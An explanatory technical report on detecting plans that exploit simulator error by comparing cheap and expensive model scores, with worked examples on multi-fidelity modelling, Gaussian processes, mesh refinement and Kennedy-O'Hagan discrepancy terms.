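# Disagreement Between Cheap and Expensive Models as a Sign That a Plan Exploits Model Error

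## Why optimizers find a model's mistakes, and how a second model can reveal them

Engineers often choose what to build by writing a computer model of the system and having an algorithm search for whatever scores best in that model. Aircraft designers choose wing shapes this way, and roboticists choose walking controllers. In reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error on a numerical reward, the search is for a *policy*, a rule that maps what a machine senses to what it does next. In this report, a *plan* is whatever the search chooses, whether a design, a controller, a policy or a sequence of actions.

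Every model is wrong about some plans. A plan that scores well because the model is wrong about it is an *exploit*, and a search over many plans often ends on one. One way to catch exploits is to score the plan again with a second model of the same system that takes more computation to run. If the two scores are very different, at least one model is wrong about the plan, and we can learn this without building anything. Statisticians, engineers and AI researchers have based several methods on this observation. These methods all miss exploits that both models get wrong in the same way, because the scores then agree.

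### Why a search favours plans that the model overrates

Let L(x) be the score that a cheap model gives to plan x, and let R(x) be the true score, meaning how the plan performs in reality. The cheap model's error is e_L(x) = L(x) − R(x), which is positive when the model overrates the plan. Rearranging gives

L(x) = R(x) + e_L(x).

A search that maximizes L therefore maximizes the sum of real performance and error. One point of error raises L exactly as much as one point of real performance, so the search has no way to favor real performance over error.

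Part of the problem would arise even if the errors were pure noise. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even when each estimate is right on average. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. Their *Correction to* that paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for options whose true values differ. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average shortfall is 0.54 and the best option is picked 73% of the time; when they are three apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The shortfall is therefore largest when the real differences are small compared with the errors. It also grows with the number of options. For thirty equally good options,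 the highest estimate is about two standard deviations too high, and for a thousand, which is fewer than optimizers routinely score, it is more than three.

A simulator's errors are worse than noise in that they persist from run to run. A fault in the code for contact between foot and floor rewards the same motion every time. It usually rewards similar motions a little too, so a search can move towards the fault in small steps.

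*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving a 1.2 kg four-legged walking robot and its simulation in MuJoCo, a widely used physics program. In early experiments, the training algorithm found policies that jerked the legs rapidly back and forth. In simulation this moved the robot forward and earned a high reward, but the real robot did not move forward. To find the fault, the team sent high-frequency commands to the simulated motors and watched whether the robot slid along the ground. They then changed the parameters that set the softness and damping of contact until the sliding stopped.

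That repair did not make the simulator's ranking of policies trustworthy. Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies in simulation and tested ten on the robot, chosen to span simulated speeds from 13 to 23 cm/s. All ten walked in the right direction, but the fastest in simulation was sixth fastest on the robot. With only ten policies, each run once for ten minutes on one robot, there is too little data to tell how much of the change in ranking came from model error and how much from chance.

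Contact is a common source of exploits because simulators model it crudely. Real materials deform, and a real foot alternately sticks and slips. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, explain that simulators instead use point contacts, simplified friction, or springs and dampers, which are quick to compute. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a study of a robotic fish, gives a more general explanation. It argues that a low-fidelity simulator is valid over a bounded range of motions, roughly the range on which its makers fitted it, and that training favors policies that leave that range because "anything the model cannot penalize is free reward". This is plausible and fits the jerking legs well, but the fish experiments do not prove it because, as the researchers acknowledge, they never ran an unconstrained policy on the fish.

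One might reply that the cure is a more accurate model. It depends on what "accurate" means. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on a single crucial step, which an optimizer can then learn to visit again and again. They tested the point on four standard control tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart. For each task they fitted a simulator to a million steps of experience and then trained a fresh policy entirely inside it. When they fitted the simulator in the ordinary way, to predict well on the data that a reward-seeking policy had collected, the fresh policy failed in three of the four tasks. When they instead gathered data where the simulator's errors were large, the fresh policy came close to the best possible score in all four.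 (The "real world" in these tests was itself MuJoCo, so they show transfer between a learned model and a hand-written one.)

Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, reports a similar mismatch. Singh took a published neural-network simulator of a four-legged robot and briefly retrained 18 copies of it on new data. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead. The original had produced policies that walk, but 13 of the 18 more accurate copies produced policies that failed.

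### Fidelity levels

Models of the same system that differ in cost and expected accuracy are called *fidelity levels*. In *Review of multi-fidelity models*, Fernández-Godino, Park and colleagues (2016) surveyed 157 papers that combine such models, most of which use just two levels, and found that the levels usually differ in one of three ways. They may include different physics. For example, a cheap model of airflow may ignore viscosity, while an expensive one includes both viscosity and the effects of turbulence. They may also solve the same equations at different resolutions, one on a coarse grid and the other on a fine one. In some papers, the lower level is a simulation and the highest is a physical experiment. The cheap model is often the kind of simulation that engineers relied on a generation earlier, when computers were weaker.

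Resolution in time matters as much as resolution in space. A simulator advances in small time steps, and shorter steps generally give more accurate results but require more computation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which an optimizer exploited steps that were too long. Researchers were evolving soft robots in a simulator that saved computation by taking longer steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced bodies with only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and when the simulator pushed them back out, the push added free energy that let the robots vibrate quickly across the floor. The researchers patched the simulator. Running the same robots again with a shorter step would have been a sensible expensive model here, since less sinking should have produced less free energy and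 a much lower speed.

A different program can also serve as the second model, though it may then be unclear which of the two to trust more. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) placed a simulated can inside a basket at 300 resting poses. The physics program PhysX, with the settings of a robot benchmark called RoboTwin, threw the can out of the basket in 91% of the poses. MuJoCo, another physics program, did so in 5% with its default settings. The team traced the ejections in the benchmark to PhysX, which calculated an overlap of about two centimetres between the can and the basket wall where they did not touch, and then removed the whole overlap in one step. But MuJoCo's figure rose to 42% when the team made its contacts respond faster, so a disagreement between programs can reflect their settings as well as their physics. This error also lowers the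 scores of policies that had put the can in the right place, so a search would avoid it rather than exploit it.

It also isn't always obvious which model has the higher fidelity. Fernández-Godino and colleagues give the example of a one-dimensional model on a fine grid and a three-dimensional model on a coarse grid. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (Chaudhuri and Willcox, 2026) presents a framework that doesn't require a full ranking. It needs one model at the top whose results the engineer trusts, and the models below it, which take less computation, can come in any order of accuracy.

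### The gap between two models

Let H(x) be the score that the expensive model gives to plan x, and let e_H(x) = H(x) − R(x) be its error. The *gap* is the difference between the two models' scores for the same plan. Writing each score as the true score plus an error gives

L(x) − H(x) = [R(x) + e_L(x)] − [R(x) + e_H(x)] = e_L(x) − e_H(x).

The true score cancels, so anyone with both models can compute the gap without a real trial. But the gap is only the difference between the two models' errors, and it does not determine either one. If the expensive model is nearly right about a plan, e_H is close to zero and the gap is close to e_L, the error that the search is exploiting. If the expensive model is a real trial, the gap equals e_L apart from measurement noise. If both models make an error of the same direction and size, that *shared error* also cancels.

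Singh's audit used a second model to check plans found in a first. Policies trained inside learned simulators were tested in a separate MuJoCo model of the robot, which Singh had built by hand. In that model, the policies from every simulator Singh had trained from scratch fell or stood still. A learned simulator of this kind is poorly suited to detecting falls because it relies on the network's own fall predictor, and the recording released by the original developers contains no falls to learn from. Singh used no hardware, so the true score is unknown, and the physics model could in principle be the one that is wrong. But there is some reason to trust it, because a policy released by the simulator's original developers walks well in it, scoring 0.942 on a scale where following the speed commands perfectly would score 1.

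A large gap between the two models' scores does not always mean that a plan exploits model error. Chaudhuri and Willcox note that a cheap model can be strongly correlated with the expensive one and still have a systematic bias. Suppose a cheap model adds three points to every plan's score and is otherwise perfect. If the expensive model is exact, every plan has a gap of three, yet the search picks the same plan it would have picked using the true scores. A plan should arouse suspicion when the cheap model scores it higher than the expensive model does, and by a large margin compared with the gaps of other plans.

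### Three plans

Suppose that a roboticist has to choose between three gaits, A, B and C. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

| Plan | Cheap model, L | Expensive model, H | True score, R | e_L | e_H | Gap, L − H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7.5 | 7 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 12 | 5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 7 |
| C | 11 | 10.5 | 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

Plan A is an ordinary trot, which both models overrate slightly. Plan B shakes its feet against a floor that the cheap model represents badly and the expensive model represents well. Plan C demands more torque than a real battery can deliver, and neither model includes the drop in the battery's voltage under load. (Aljalbout and colleagues say that simulators rarely model batteries.)

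A search on the cheap model alone picks B, which scores 12 in the model and 4.5 in reality. The *regret* of a choice is the true score of the best available plan minus the true score of the chosen one. *Valuing Winners* (2026) stresses that regret depends only on true scores, so an inflated estimate does no harm by itself if the best plan is still chosen. Here the best plan is A, with a true score of 7, so the regret of choosing B is 2.5.

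Suppose the roboticist adds a check that rejects any plan with a gap above 2. Plan B, with a gap of 7, is rejected. If A and B were the only candidates, the roboticist would then choose A and have a regret of zero. But C has a gap of only 0.5, so it passes the check, and its cheap score of 11 beats A's 8. The roboticist builds C, gets a true score of 3, and has a regret of 4. In this example the check makes the result worse, because without it the roboticist would have built B, whose exploit does less damage than C's.

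A stricter threshold would not help, because plans A and C have the same gap, and any rule based only on the gap must keep both or discard both. Replacing the cheap model with the expensive one for every plan would not help either, because the expensive model also ranks C first, at 10.5.

### Estimating scores for plans nobody has run

With three plans, the roboticist can run the expensive model, H, on each one. In practice, people can run L on very many plans but H on only a few, so for most plans they have to estimate what H would return.

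The usual tool is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model of an unknown function that gives a best guess and a standard deviation at every input. Engineers call it Kriging, which Fernández-Godino and colleagues found to be one of the two most common ways of combining fidelity levels. Before seeing any data, a Gaussian process treats the scores of any set of plans as jointly normal random variables, with correlations that typically shrink as the plans become less alike. Each new score then shifts the guesses for similar plans and reduces their standard deviations. Suppose the initial guess is 0 for every plan, with a standard deviation of 3, and the expensive model returns a score of 5 for one of them. For a neighbouring plan with a correlation of 0.8, the guess becomes 0.8 × 5 = 4 and the standard deviation falls to 3 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 1.8. For a plan with a correlation of 0, nothing changes.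 With many scores, the same calculation uses matrices. If y lists the scores so far (measured from the initial guess), K holds the covariances among the plans already scored and k(x) holds their covariances with a new plan x, then the guess for x is the initial guess plus k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y, and the variance at x is its initial variance minus k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x). The variance formula does not include the observed scores, so the standard deviation depends on which plans were scored and on the correlations that the user assumed, and it will be wrong if those correlations are wrong.

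*Bayesian optimization* fits a statistical model of this kind to the scores seen so far, then uses a rule called the *acquisition function* to choose the next plan and which model to run it on. It repeats these steps until the budget runs out.

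## What a gap says about the error left in the expensive model

Suppose the cheap model gives a gait a score of 8 and the expensive model gives it a 5. The roboticist could simply use the 5, since it comes from the better model, and it isn't obvious why the 8 or the gap of 3 should still matter.

One possible reason to keep the gap is that gaps tend to follow patterns, so the gaps on a few plans can help predict the gap on plans that nobody has run in the expensive model. Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, describes a simple version of this. Engineers run both models on training inputs and record the mean and covariance of the differences. They then use only the cheap model, shifting its output by the mean difference and adding the covariance to the measurement noise. Medical imaging researchers have used this method to reduce bias in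 reconstructions on coarse grids.

A large gap might also mean that a plan is hard to model, and that the expensive model is therefore wrong about it too. The gap would then help the roboticist estimate e_H, the error that remains after the expensive run. That depends on how the two models' errors are related.

### Correlated errors

Suppose that the two errors on a plan are jointly normal with mean zero, that e_L has a standard deviation of 3 and e_H a standard deviation of 2, and that their correlation is r. The variance of the gap is then

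Var(e_L − e_H) = 3² + 2² − 2 × r × 3 × 2 = 13 − 12r,

and its covariance with the expensive model's error is

Cov(e_L − e_H, e_H) = r × 3 × 2 − 2² = 6r − 4.

Suppose also that the roboticist knows nothing else about the true score. The best guess for e_H is then the gap times its covariance with e_H, divided by the variance of the gap. Seeing the gap reduces the variance of e_H, which was 4, by the square of that covariance divided by the variance of the gap. At r = 0, for example, the variance falls to 4 − 16/13 ≈ 2.77, a standard deviation of 1.66. The last two columns below apply this to the gait that scored 8 and 5.

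| Correlation r | Variance of gap | Covariance with e_H | Standard deviation of e_H, given the gap | Best guess of e_H | Best guess of true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | −4 | 1.66 | −0.9 | 5.9 |
| 2/3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.76 | 1.9 | 3.1 |

So the same gap of 3 can suggest that the expensive model's score for the gait is too low, suggest that it is too high, or give no information either way. To see why, we can write the cheap model's error as e_L = b × e_H + noise, where e_H is the expensive model's error, the noise is independent of e_H, and b = 1.5r with these standard deviations. The gap is then (b − 1) × e_H + noise.

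When r = 0, b is zero and the gap contains −e_H. A cheap score above the expensive one is mild evidence that the expensive score is too low, and the best guess lies between the two. When r = 0.9, b is 1.35, so the cheap model repeats the expensive model's error in magnified form. If the cheap score is higher, the expensive score is probably also too high, and the best guess lies below both.

When r = 2/3, b is exactly 1. The cheap model then has all of the expensive model's error plus independent error of its own, and the gap consists only of the independent part. I think this is the most worrying case, because engineers often make a cheap model by simplifying the expensive one further. If neither model includes the battery and the cheap one also treats contact crudely, the gap includes the error from the crude contact but not the error from leaving out the battery.

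Particle physicists use the same arithmetic to combine two measurements of one quantity. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (Lista, 2016) shows that the less precise measurement gets zero weight when r equals the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, here 2/3, and negative weight when r is higher. The combined uncertainty is largest at that ratio. Above it, the uncertainty depends strongly on r, so misestimating r slightly can make the result look much more certain than it is.

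The roboticist cannot get r from the two models alone, because very different errors can produce the same gaps. Suppose the gaps have a variance of 5. If the cheap and expensive models' errors have standard deviations of 3 and 2, with r = 2/3, the gap is useless for estimating e_H. The same variance could come from standard deviations of 1 and 2 with r = 0, in which case knowing the gap would reduce the standard deviation of e_H from 2 to about 0.9. Only real trials, or knowledge of how the models were built, can separate these cases. In practice people often use a formula instead. *A BRAVE Alloy Design Campaign (Bayesian Risk-aware Alloy discoVery and Exploration)* (2026) estimates the correlations between its information sources with a technique called reification, then combines the sources using the general form of Lista's weights, so the quality of the result depends on the accuracy of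 those estimates.

When the errors are jointly normal, as in the table, the standard deviation of e_H after seeing the gap is the same for a gap of 0.1 as for a gap of 10. The common intuition that a bigger gap means more uncertainty requires a further assumption, that some plans are harder than others for both models. Suppose that r is 2/3 throughout, but that on half the plans both standard deviations are doubled, to 6 and 4. A gap of 6 then makes it 88% likely that the plan is a hard one, and the standard deviation of e_H is 3.8, compared with 2.8 for a gap of zero. The gap still doesn't show whether the expensive score is too high or too low, but it helps predict how far off the score may be.

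### Mesh refinement

Engineers often use a cheap model that solves the same equations as the expensive one, but on a coarser grid of cells, or mesh. In that case, theory often predicts the ratio of the two models' errors.

Let f(h) be the score computed with cells of width h, and let f₀ be the score that an exact solution of the equations would give. For a method of order p, once the cells are small enough,

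f(h) ≈ f₀ + A × hᵖ,

where A is an unknown constant. Let the coarse cells be q times as wide as the fine ones. The error in solving the equations is A × hᵖ on the fine mesh and qᵖ times as large on the coarse mesh, so the gap is (qᵖ − 1) times the fine-mesh error. Dividing by that factor gives

remaining error on the fine mesh ≈ gap / (qᵖ − 1).

Subtracting this estimate from the fine-mesh score is called *Richardson extrapolation*. With a second-order method (p = 2) and a halved mesh (q = 2), the factor is 3. If the coarse mesh gives 11.2 and the fine mesh gives 10.3, the gap is 0.9. The estimated error in the fine-mesh score is then 0.3, and the extrapolated score is 10.0. In the notation used above, b is 4 and there is no noise.

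The estimated error depends on the method's order. With a first-order method, the same gap of 0.9 would imply a remaining error of 0.9. A third mesh lets engineers estimate the order from the results, because successive gaps should shrink by a factor of qᵖ. The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on a NASA website, gives an example in which the pressure recovery of an air inlet came out as 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050 on three meshes, each twice as fine as the last. The gaps shrink by a factor of 3.45, so p is about 1.79, a little below the theoretical 2. The estimated error remaining on the finest mesh is 0.0008, and the extrapolated value is 0.9713.

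Engineers don't always trust the extrapolated value, and many report an error band around the fine-mesh score instead. The standard band is the *grid convergence index*, which Roache (1994) proposed in *Perspective: A Method for Uniform Reporting of Grid Refinement Studies*. It is the estimated remaining error multiplied by a safety factor, usually given as a percentage of the score. The NPARC tutorial recommends a factor of 3 for two meshes and 1.25 for three or more. With two meshes, a second-order method and a halved cell width, the estimated error is a third of the gap, so multiplying by 3 makes the half-width of the band equal to the gap. In the example with a gap of 0.9, the band runs from 9.4 to 11.2.

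Bect, Zio and colleagues (2021), in *On the quantification of discretization uncertainty*, tested the index on 54 versions of a bending beam whose equations have a known exact solution. With a safety factor of 3, the band contained the exact value in every version, for all four displacements they measured. They also tried 23 Gaussian process models of the error. Some gave narrower bands that still nearly always contained the exact value, but others gave bands that were much too narrow or uselessly wide.

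One of those statistical models is the mesh version of r = 2/3. It treats the extra error on a coarser mesh as independent of the error on the finer one, so its extrapolated value is the fine-mesh score. For a gap of 0.9, Richardson extrapolation estimates an error of 0.3 in that score, while this model's estimate is zero. Bect and colleagues proved that this model is wrong here, because the errors it generates almost never follow the hᵖ rule.

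The rule can fail, however, because Richardson extrapolation is accurate only when the meshes are fine enough (Phillips and Roy, 2014), and the NPARC tutorial warns that it is invalid near shocks and other discontinuities. The tutorial checks whether the meshes are fine enough by computing a ratio that should be close to 1, and in the inlet example it is 1.002. This is weak evidence because the example estimates p from the same three results, so the ratio reduces algebraically to 0.97050/0.96854, the fine score divided by the medium one, and would be close to 1 whenever those two scores are close. The agreement between the estimated order of 1.79 and the theoretical 2 is more informative.

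Extrapolation can also fail in chaotic systems. *Extensions to Multifidelity Monte Carlo Methods for Simulations of Chaotic Systems* (2021) used a Bayesian form of Richardson extrapolation to estimate how strongly cheap and expensive models correlate. The estimates were poor at two outlying points, each time because the cheaper models behaved qualitatively differently from the best one in a single run out of 192. Detecting this required the expensive results. Exploits may well cause the same problem. The simulated robots that sank into the floor between time steps exploited a behaviour that a shorter step might remove, and an error that vanishes abruptly does not shrink in a known ratio.

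Even when the rule holds, it covers only errors in solving the equations. The expensive model's error has two parts:

e_H = [f(h) − f₀] + [f₀ − R].

Refining the mesh changes the part in the first bracket. The part in the second bracket comes from the equations themselves and their input values, such as a friction coefficient, and is a shared error because it is the same on every mesh. If it adds 4 points to the score, an extrapolated score of 10.0 corresponds to a true score of 6, and further refinement will only bring the simulation closer to 10.0.

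Smyl similarly splits the total error into structural, parameter and numerical parts, and adds that data often cannot separate them. Separating them is hardest when the cheap model uses simpler physics, not just a coarser mesh. *Elastic Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Model Calibration* (2026) points out that the cheap model's bias can then look like an error in the form of the model, and leaves separating the two to future work.

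### Carrying a verified property to the expensive model

A bound on the gap has a use that requires no knowledge of r. Suppose an engineer has proved that a plan is safe in the cheap model, meaning that its safety score is above some threshold T, and wants to know whether it is also safe in the expensive one. If the gap is at most ε in size for every plan, and L(x) > T + ε, then

H(x) ≥ L(x) − ε > T.

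With a safety threshold of 6 and a gap of at most 2 between the two models' scores, any plan that scores above 8 in the cheap model is also safe in the expensive model, so we don't need to run it there.

For a controller, the two models must stay close throughout a run, and small differences at each step can add up. To limit this, Girard (2010), in *Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation*, requires a matching between the states of the two systems. Matched states must have outputs within ε of each other, and whatever step one system takes, the other must be able to take a step that leaves them matched. Girard then shrinks the safe region by ε, designs a controller that keeps the simple system inside the smaller region, and proves that the corresponding controller keeps the original system inside the full region. The margin also rules out some actions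 that were in fact safe.

In *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024) instead bound the gap over a single step and treat it as a disturbance that the controller must withstand. They compared a simple mathematical model of a pendulum with the physics program PyBullet at a grid of sampled states, spaced so that every possible state was close to a sample. To cover the states in between, they added a margin based on how fast the gap can change between states. In PyBullet, the pendulum left the safe region under a controller designed without the bound and stayed inside under one designed with it. They describe the guarantee as 100% correct, but it depends on the limit on how fast the gap can change, which they estimated from a finite number of samples. A pendulum also has only two state variables, and the number of samples needed to cover the possible states grows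 very quickly as variables are added.

The bound also assumed that the simulator gives the same result every time. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) ran their earlier controller for a small wheeled robot 1,000 times from the same starting point in Gazebo, a simulator with random variation. The robot hit an obstacle in 44 runs. With a new controller, based on a bound that allows for the randomness, it had no collisions in 1,000 runs. The formal guarantee, however, is only that the average path is safe, with a probability of about 96%.

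Both papers assume that the simulator is close to the real system, so their results don't yet establish safety in reality. To drop that assumption, an engineer needs a separate bound on e_H and must add it to the margin. For example, if the expensive model can overrate a plan by at most 1.5, the cheap model's score must exceed 9.5 instead of 8.

### Why a bound from sampled plans does not cover a selected plan

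The transfer argument needs a bound that holds for every plan, or at least for the plan the engineer will use. Engineers often have only a bound estimated from a random sample. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured the one-step difference between a simple model and real wheeled robots for 600 randomly chosen states and commands, and the largest difference was 0.198. If more than 0.5% of all draws exceeded that figure, the chance that none of the 600 did would be at most 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%. So they had 95% confidence that at least 99.5% of draws are no larger than 0.198. Controllers they verified with such bounds then succeeded in all 40 further tests on the wheeled robots and all 10 on a four-legged one.

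That guarantee applies only to draws from the same distribution, and the largest difference in the sample is only a lower limit on the worst difference. An optimizer does not draw at random. Suppose a similar bound covers 99.5% of plans and a search scores a million of them. Up to 5,000 could lie outside the bound, and those that the cheap model greatly overrates are the most likely to score highest.

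*PruneShift* (2026), a paper on choosing which parts of a neural network to remove, shows that the squared error of the selected option can be as much as N times the average squared error over all N options. For example, if the cheap model scores 999 of 1,000 plans correctly and overrates the other by 10 points, the average squared error is only 0.1. But if the search picks the overrated plan, the squared error for that plan is 100.

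Experiments have found the same problem in less extreme forms. *Beyond the training set* (2023) reports a search for protein sequences in which the model's error rose sharply as the optimization went on, even though its error on randomly held-out sequences was low. Most of the later designs did not meet basic requirements for a working protein.

Flynn (2026), in *Fidelity Regret*, tested predictions of the gap itself, for genetic circuits scored by a cheap simulator and by a more detailed calculation of how cleanly a circuit's cells switch on and off. Flynn measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average, and negative for worse ones. R² ranged from 0.52 to 0.97 on randomly held-out designs, but from −1.33 to 0.70 when Flynn shifted the test towards designs that an optimizer prefers. On the designs that the optimizers returned, the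 median was 0.21. For one yeast library, correcting the cheap score with the predicted gap made errors 34% larger. Predictions of a different gap, for the burden that a circuit places on cell growth, still had a median R² of 0.74 on returned designs. Flynn's two simulators measure somewhat different properties, so these gaps are not purely model error.

An engineer can run the expensive model on the plan that the search returns, which gives that plan's gap directly and avoids relying on a sampled bound, though choosing the best of many checked plans introduces its own bias. Estimates from random plans are safer as a guide to which plans to run next.

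## Modelling the difference explicitly: Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy terms

Past gaps can guide the choice of the next expensive run only if they help us predict the gap on plans not yet run in the expensive model. Statisticians usually treat the difference as an unknown function of the plan, δ(x), and estimate it with a Gaussian process. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan published two statistical models of this kind. In their 2000 model, δ is the difference between two computer models. In their 2001 model, it is the difference between a computer model and reality. The equations look alike, but the distinction matters for finding exploits because an error that both computer models share cancels in the 2000 δ and appears in full in the 2001 δ.

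### Linking a cheap model to an expensive one

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, wanted to predict the output of a slow program from a few runs of it and many runs of a faster approximation. Their example used two versions of an oil reservoir simulator. For a cheap model L and an expensive model H, they assumed that

H(x) = ρ × L(x) + δ(x),

where ρ is a constant and L and δ are independent Gaussian processes. Geostatisticians call this kind of prediction, which draws on scattered measurements of two related quantities, *co-kriging*.

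If ρ is 1, δ is the gap with its sign reversed. Plan B, the foot-shaking gait, has a gap of 7 and so a δ of −7. For other values of ρ, δ can be more informative than the gap. Suppose the cheap model doubles every score. The gap then grows with the score, although the cheap model ranks all the plans correctly. Fitting the equation gives ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0, so no plan looks suspicious. A constant bias is equally harmless. It becomes the average of δ, and only variation in δ between plans can change the ranking.

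Le Gratiet (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of hierarchical multi-fidelity codes*, derives the equation from an assumption about what cheap runs can tell us:

Cov(H(x), L(x′) | L(x)) = 0 for every other plan x′.

In words, once we have the cheap score of a plan, we learn nothing more about its expensive score from cheap runs on other plans. This fits the equation above because a cheap run leaves only δ(x) unknown in H(x), and cheap scores carry no information about δ.

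This assumption ignores the cheap scores of similar plans, which can help detect exploits. Suppose a plan's cheap score is 6 points above average. If a very similar plan also scores 6 above average, the high score is probably real. If the similar plan scores only 1 above average, a local fault in the cheap model becomes more likely. For example, let expensive scores have a standard deviation of 2, and let each cheap score be the expensive score plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the two plans' expensive scores have a correlation of 0.9 and their errors are uncorrelated. The best guess for the first plan's expensive score is then 5.3 above average when the similar plan scores 6, and 3.8 when it scores 1. Under Kennedy and O'Hagan's assumption, the guess is 4.8 in both cases.

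That 4.8 comes from ρ, which is 0.8 in this example. A value below 1 pulls high scores from the cheap model back towards the average, so it corrects for the ordinary overrating of winners that Smith and Winkler described. It does much less to correct the scores of exploits, whose errors are far larger than typical.

### Fitting and predicting

Le Gratiet describes the fitting for the convenient case where every plan run on the expensive model also has a score from the cheap one. The engineer first fits a Gaussian process to all the cheap model's scores by estimating their average, their variance and a *length scale*, which sets how far apart two plans must be before their scores become nearly unrelated.

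Next, the engineer takes the plans that have both scores and regresses the expensive scores on the cheap ones. The slope is ρ, and δ is whatever the slope doesn't explain. The regression gives neighbouring plans less weight because their values of δ are similar, so they partly repeat the same information. The engineer then estimates the average, variance and length scale of δ. Because L and δ are independent, this fit can be done separately from the fit of L.

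To predict the expensive score of a new plan, the engineer combines the two Gaussian processes:

best guess for H(x) = ρ × best guess for L(x) + best guess for δ(x),

variance of H(x) = ρ² × variance of L(x) + variance of δ(x).

If the engineer has already run the cheap model on the plan, L(x) is known exactly and has zero variance, so all the remaining uncertainty is about δ.

*Bayesian Hierarchical Emulators for Multi-Level Models* (2025) explains that this method needs fewer runs of the expensive model because it replaces one hard function with two easier ones, and L can be estimated from the many runs of the cheap model. The saving depends on δ being simpler than H, which is plausible when the cheap model's errors vary gradually. But an exploit may be a place where δ changes abruptly.

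The formulas also treat ρ, the variances and the length scales as known, although the engineer has only estimated them. Le Gratiet notes that the resulting variance may be too small, and gives a Bayesian version that averages over possible values of some of these parameters.

### Predicting plan B

Suppose we place gaits on a line according to how fast they shake the robot's feet, with plan A at x = 0.2 and plan B at x = 0.8. The roboticist has run the cheap model on both plans, getting 8 for A and 12 for B, but has so far run the expensive model only on plan A, getting 7.5. With ρ = 1, δ(0.2) = 7.5 − 8 = −0.5.

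Suppose that δ has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3 before any expensive run, and that its correlation between two plans a distance d apart is

exp(−d² / (2 × 0.3²)).

This is the *squared-exponential* kernel with a length scale of 0.3. Plans A and B are 0.6 apart, so their correlation is exp(−2), or 0.135. The calculation for plan B is then

best guess for δ(0.8) = 0.135 × (−0.5) = −0.07,

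standard deviation = 3 × √(1 − 0.135²) = 2.97.

B's predicted expensive score is therefore 12 − 0.07, or about 11.9 ± 3.0. Before the run, the calculation gives B a 93% chance of beating A in the expensive model. B actually scores 5, which is 2.3 standard deviations below the prediction.

Far from tested plans, the best guess for δ returns to its average, here zero, so the predicted expensive score equals the cheap score. A search that uses only the best guesses would pick B, as would a search on the cheap model alone. The only warning is the standard deviation of 3, which reflects B's distance from plan A. A gait at x = 0.8 that didn't exploit model error would have the same standard deviation.

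The size of the warning also depends on the standard deviation and length scale assumed for δ. If the roboticist had concluded from δ = −0.5 on plan A that δ has a standard deviation of only 0.5, the prediction for B would be 11.9 ± 0.5, and the actual score would be 14 standard deviations away. With the original standard deviation of 3 but a length scale of 1, the prediction would be 11.6 ± 1.6, and the actual score would be 4 standard deviations away.

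More data on ordinary gaits may not show which settings are right. *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026) reports a test in which the settings were fitted to the exact values of a simulated δ, which nobody has in practice. Even then, quite different combinations of variance and length scale fitted about equally well.

Running plan B on the expensive model adds δ(0.8) = −7 to the data and corrects the predictions for nearby plans. At x = 0.7, the best guess for δ becomes −6.6, with a standard deviation of 0.9, so a gait there with a cheap score of 11.5 now has a predicted expensive score of 4.9. At x = 1.5, however, the best guess for δ is only −0.5, and its standard deviation is still almost 3. If the cheap model has another fault there, the search can exploit it next.

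### Linking a model to reality

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, addressed a different problem. A simulator often has inputs whose right values nobody knows, such as the friction coefficient of a floor. Engineers *calibrate* the simulator by adjusting these inputs until its output matches real measurements. Kennedy and O'Hagan wanted to do this while admitting that even the best-fitting inputs leave some mismatch. They illustrated the method with data from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia. Their equation is

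observation at x = ρ × η(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise,

where η is the simulator, θ stands for the unknown inputs, called *calibration parameters*, and the noise is measurement error. Many later accounts set ρ to 1, as the rest of this discussion does.

| | 2000 model | 2001 model |
|---|---|---|
| What δ connects | Cheap model and expensive model | Simulator and reality |
| δ when ρ = 1 | H − L = e_H − e_L | R − η, the simulator's error with its sign reversed |
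| Error shared by both computer models | Cancels | Included |
| Data needed to learn δ | Expensive runs | Real trials |
| Calibration parameters θ | None | Estimated together with δ |

Plan C, the gait that drains the battery, shows the difference. The δ between its two model scores is only −0.5. The δ between the expensive model and reality is 3 − 10.5 = −7.5, but the roboticist can learn that only from the real robot. (Some statisticians similarly separate internal discrepancy, which experiments on a simulator can reveal, from external discrepancy, which they cannot.)

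Engineers who have field observations as well as outputs from both simulators can use both kinds of δ. *Prediction and Computer Model Calibration Using Outputs From Multi-fidelity Simulators* (2012) uses one discrepancy function to link the low-fidelity simulator to the high-fidelity one, and another to link the high-fidelity simulator to field observations.

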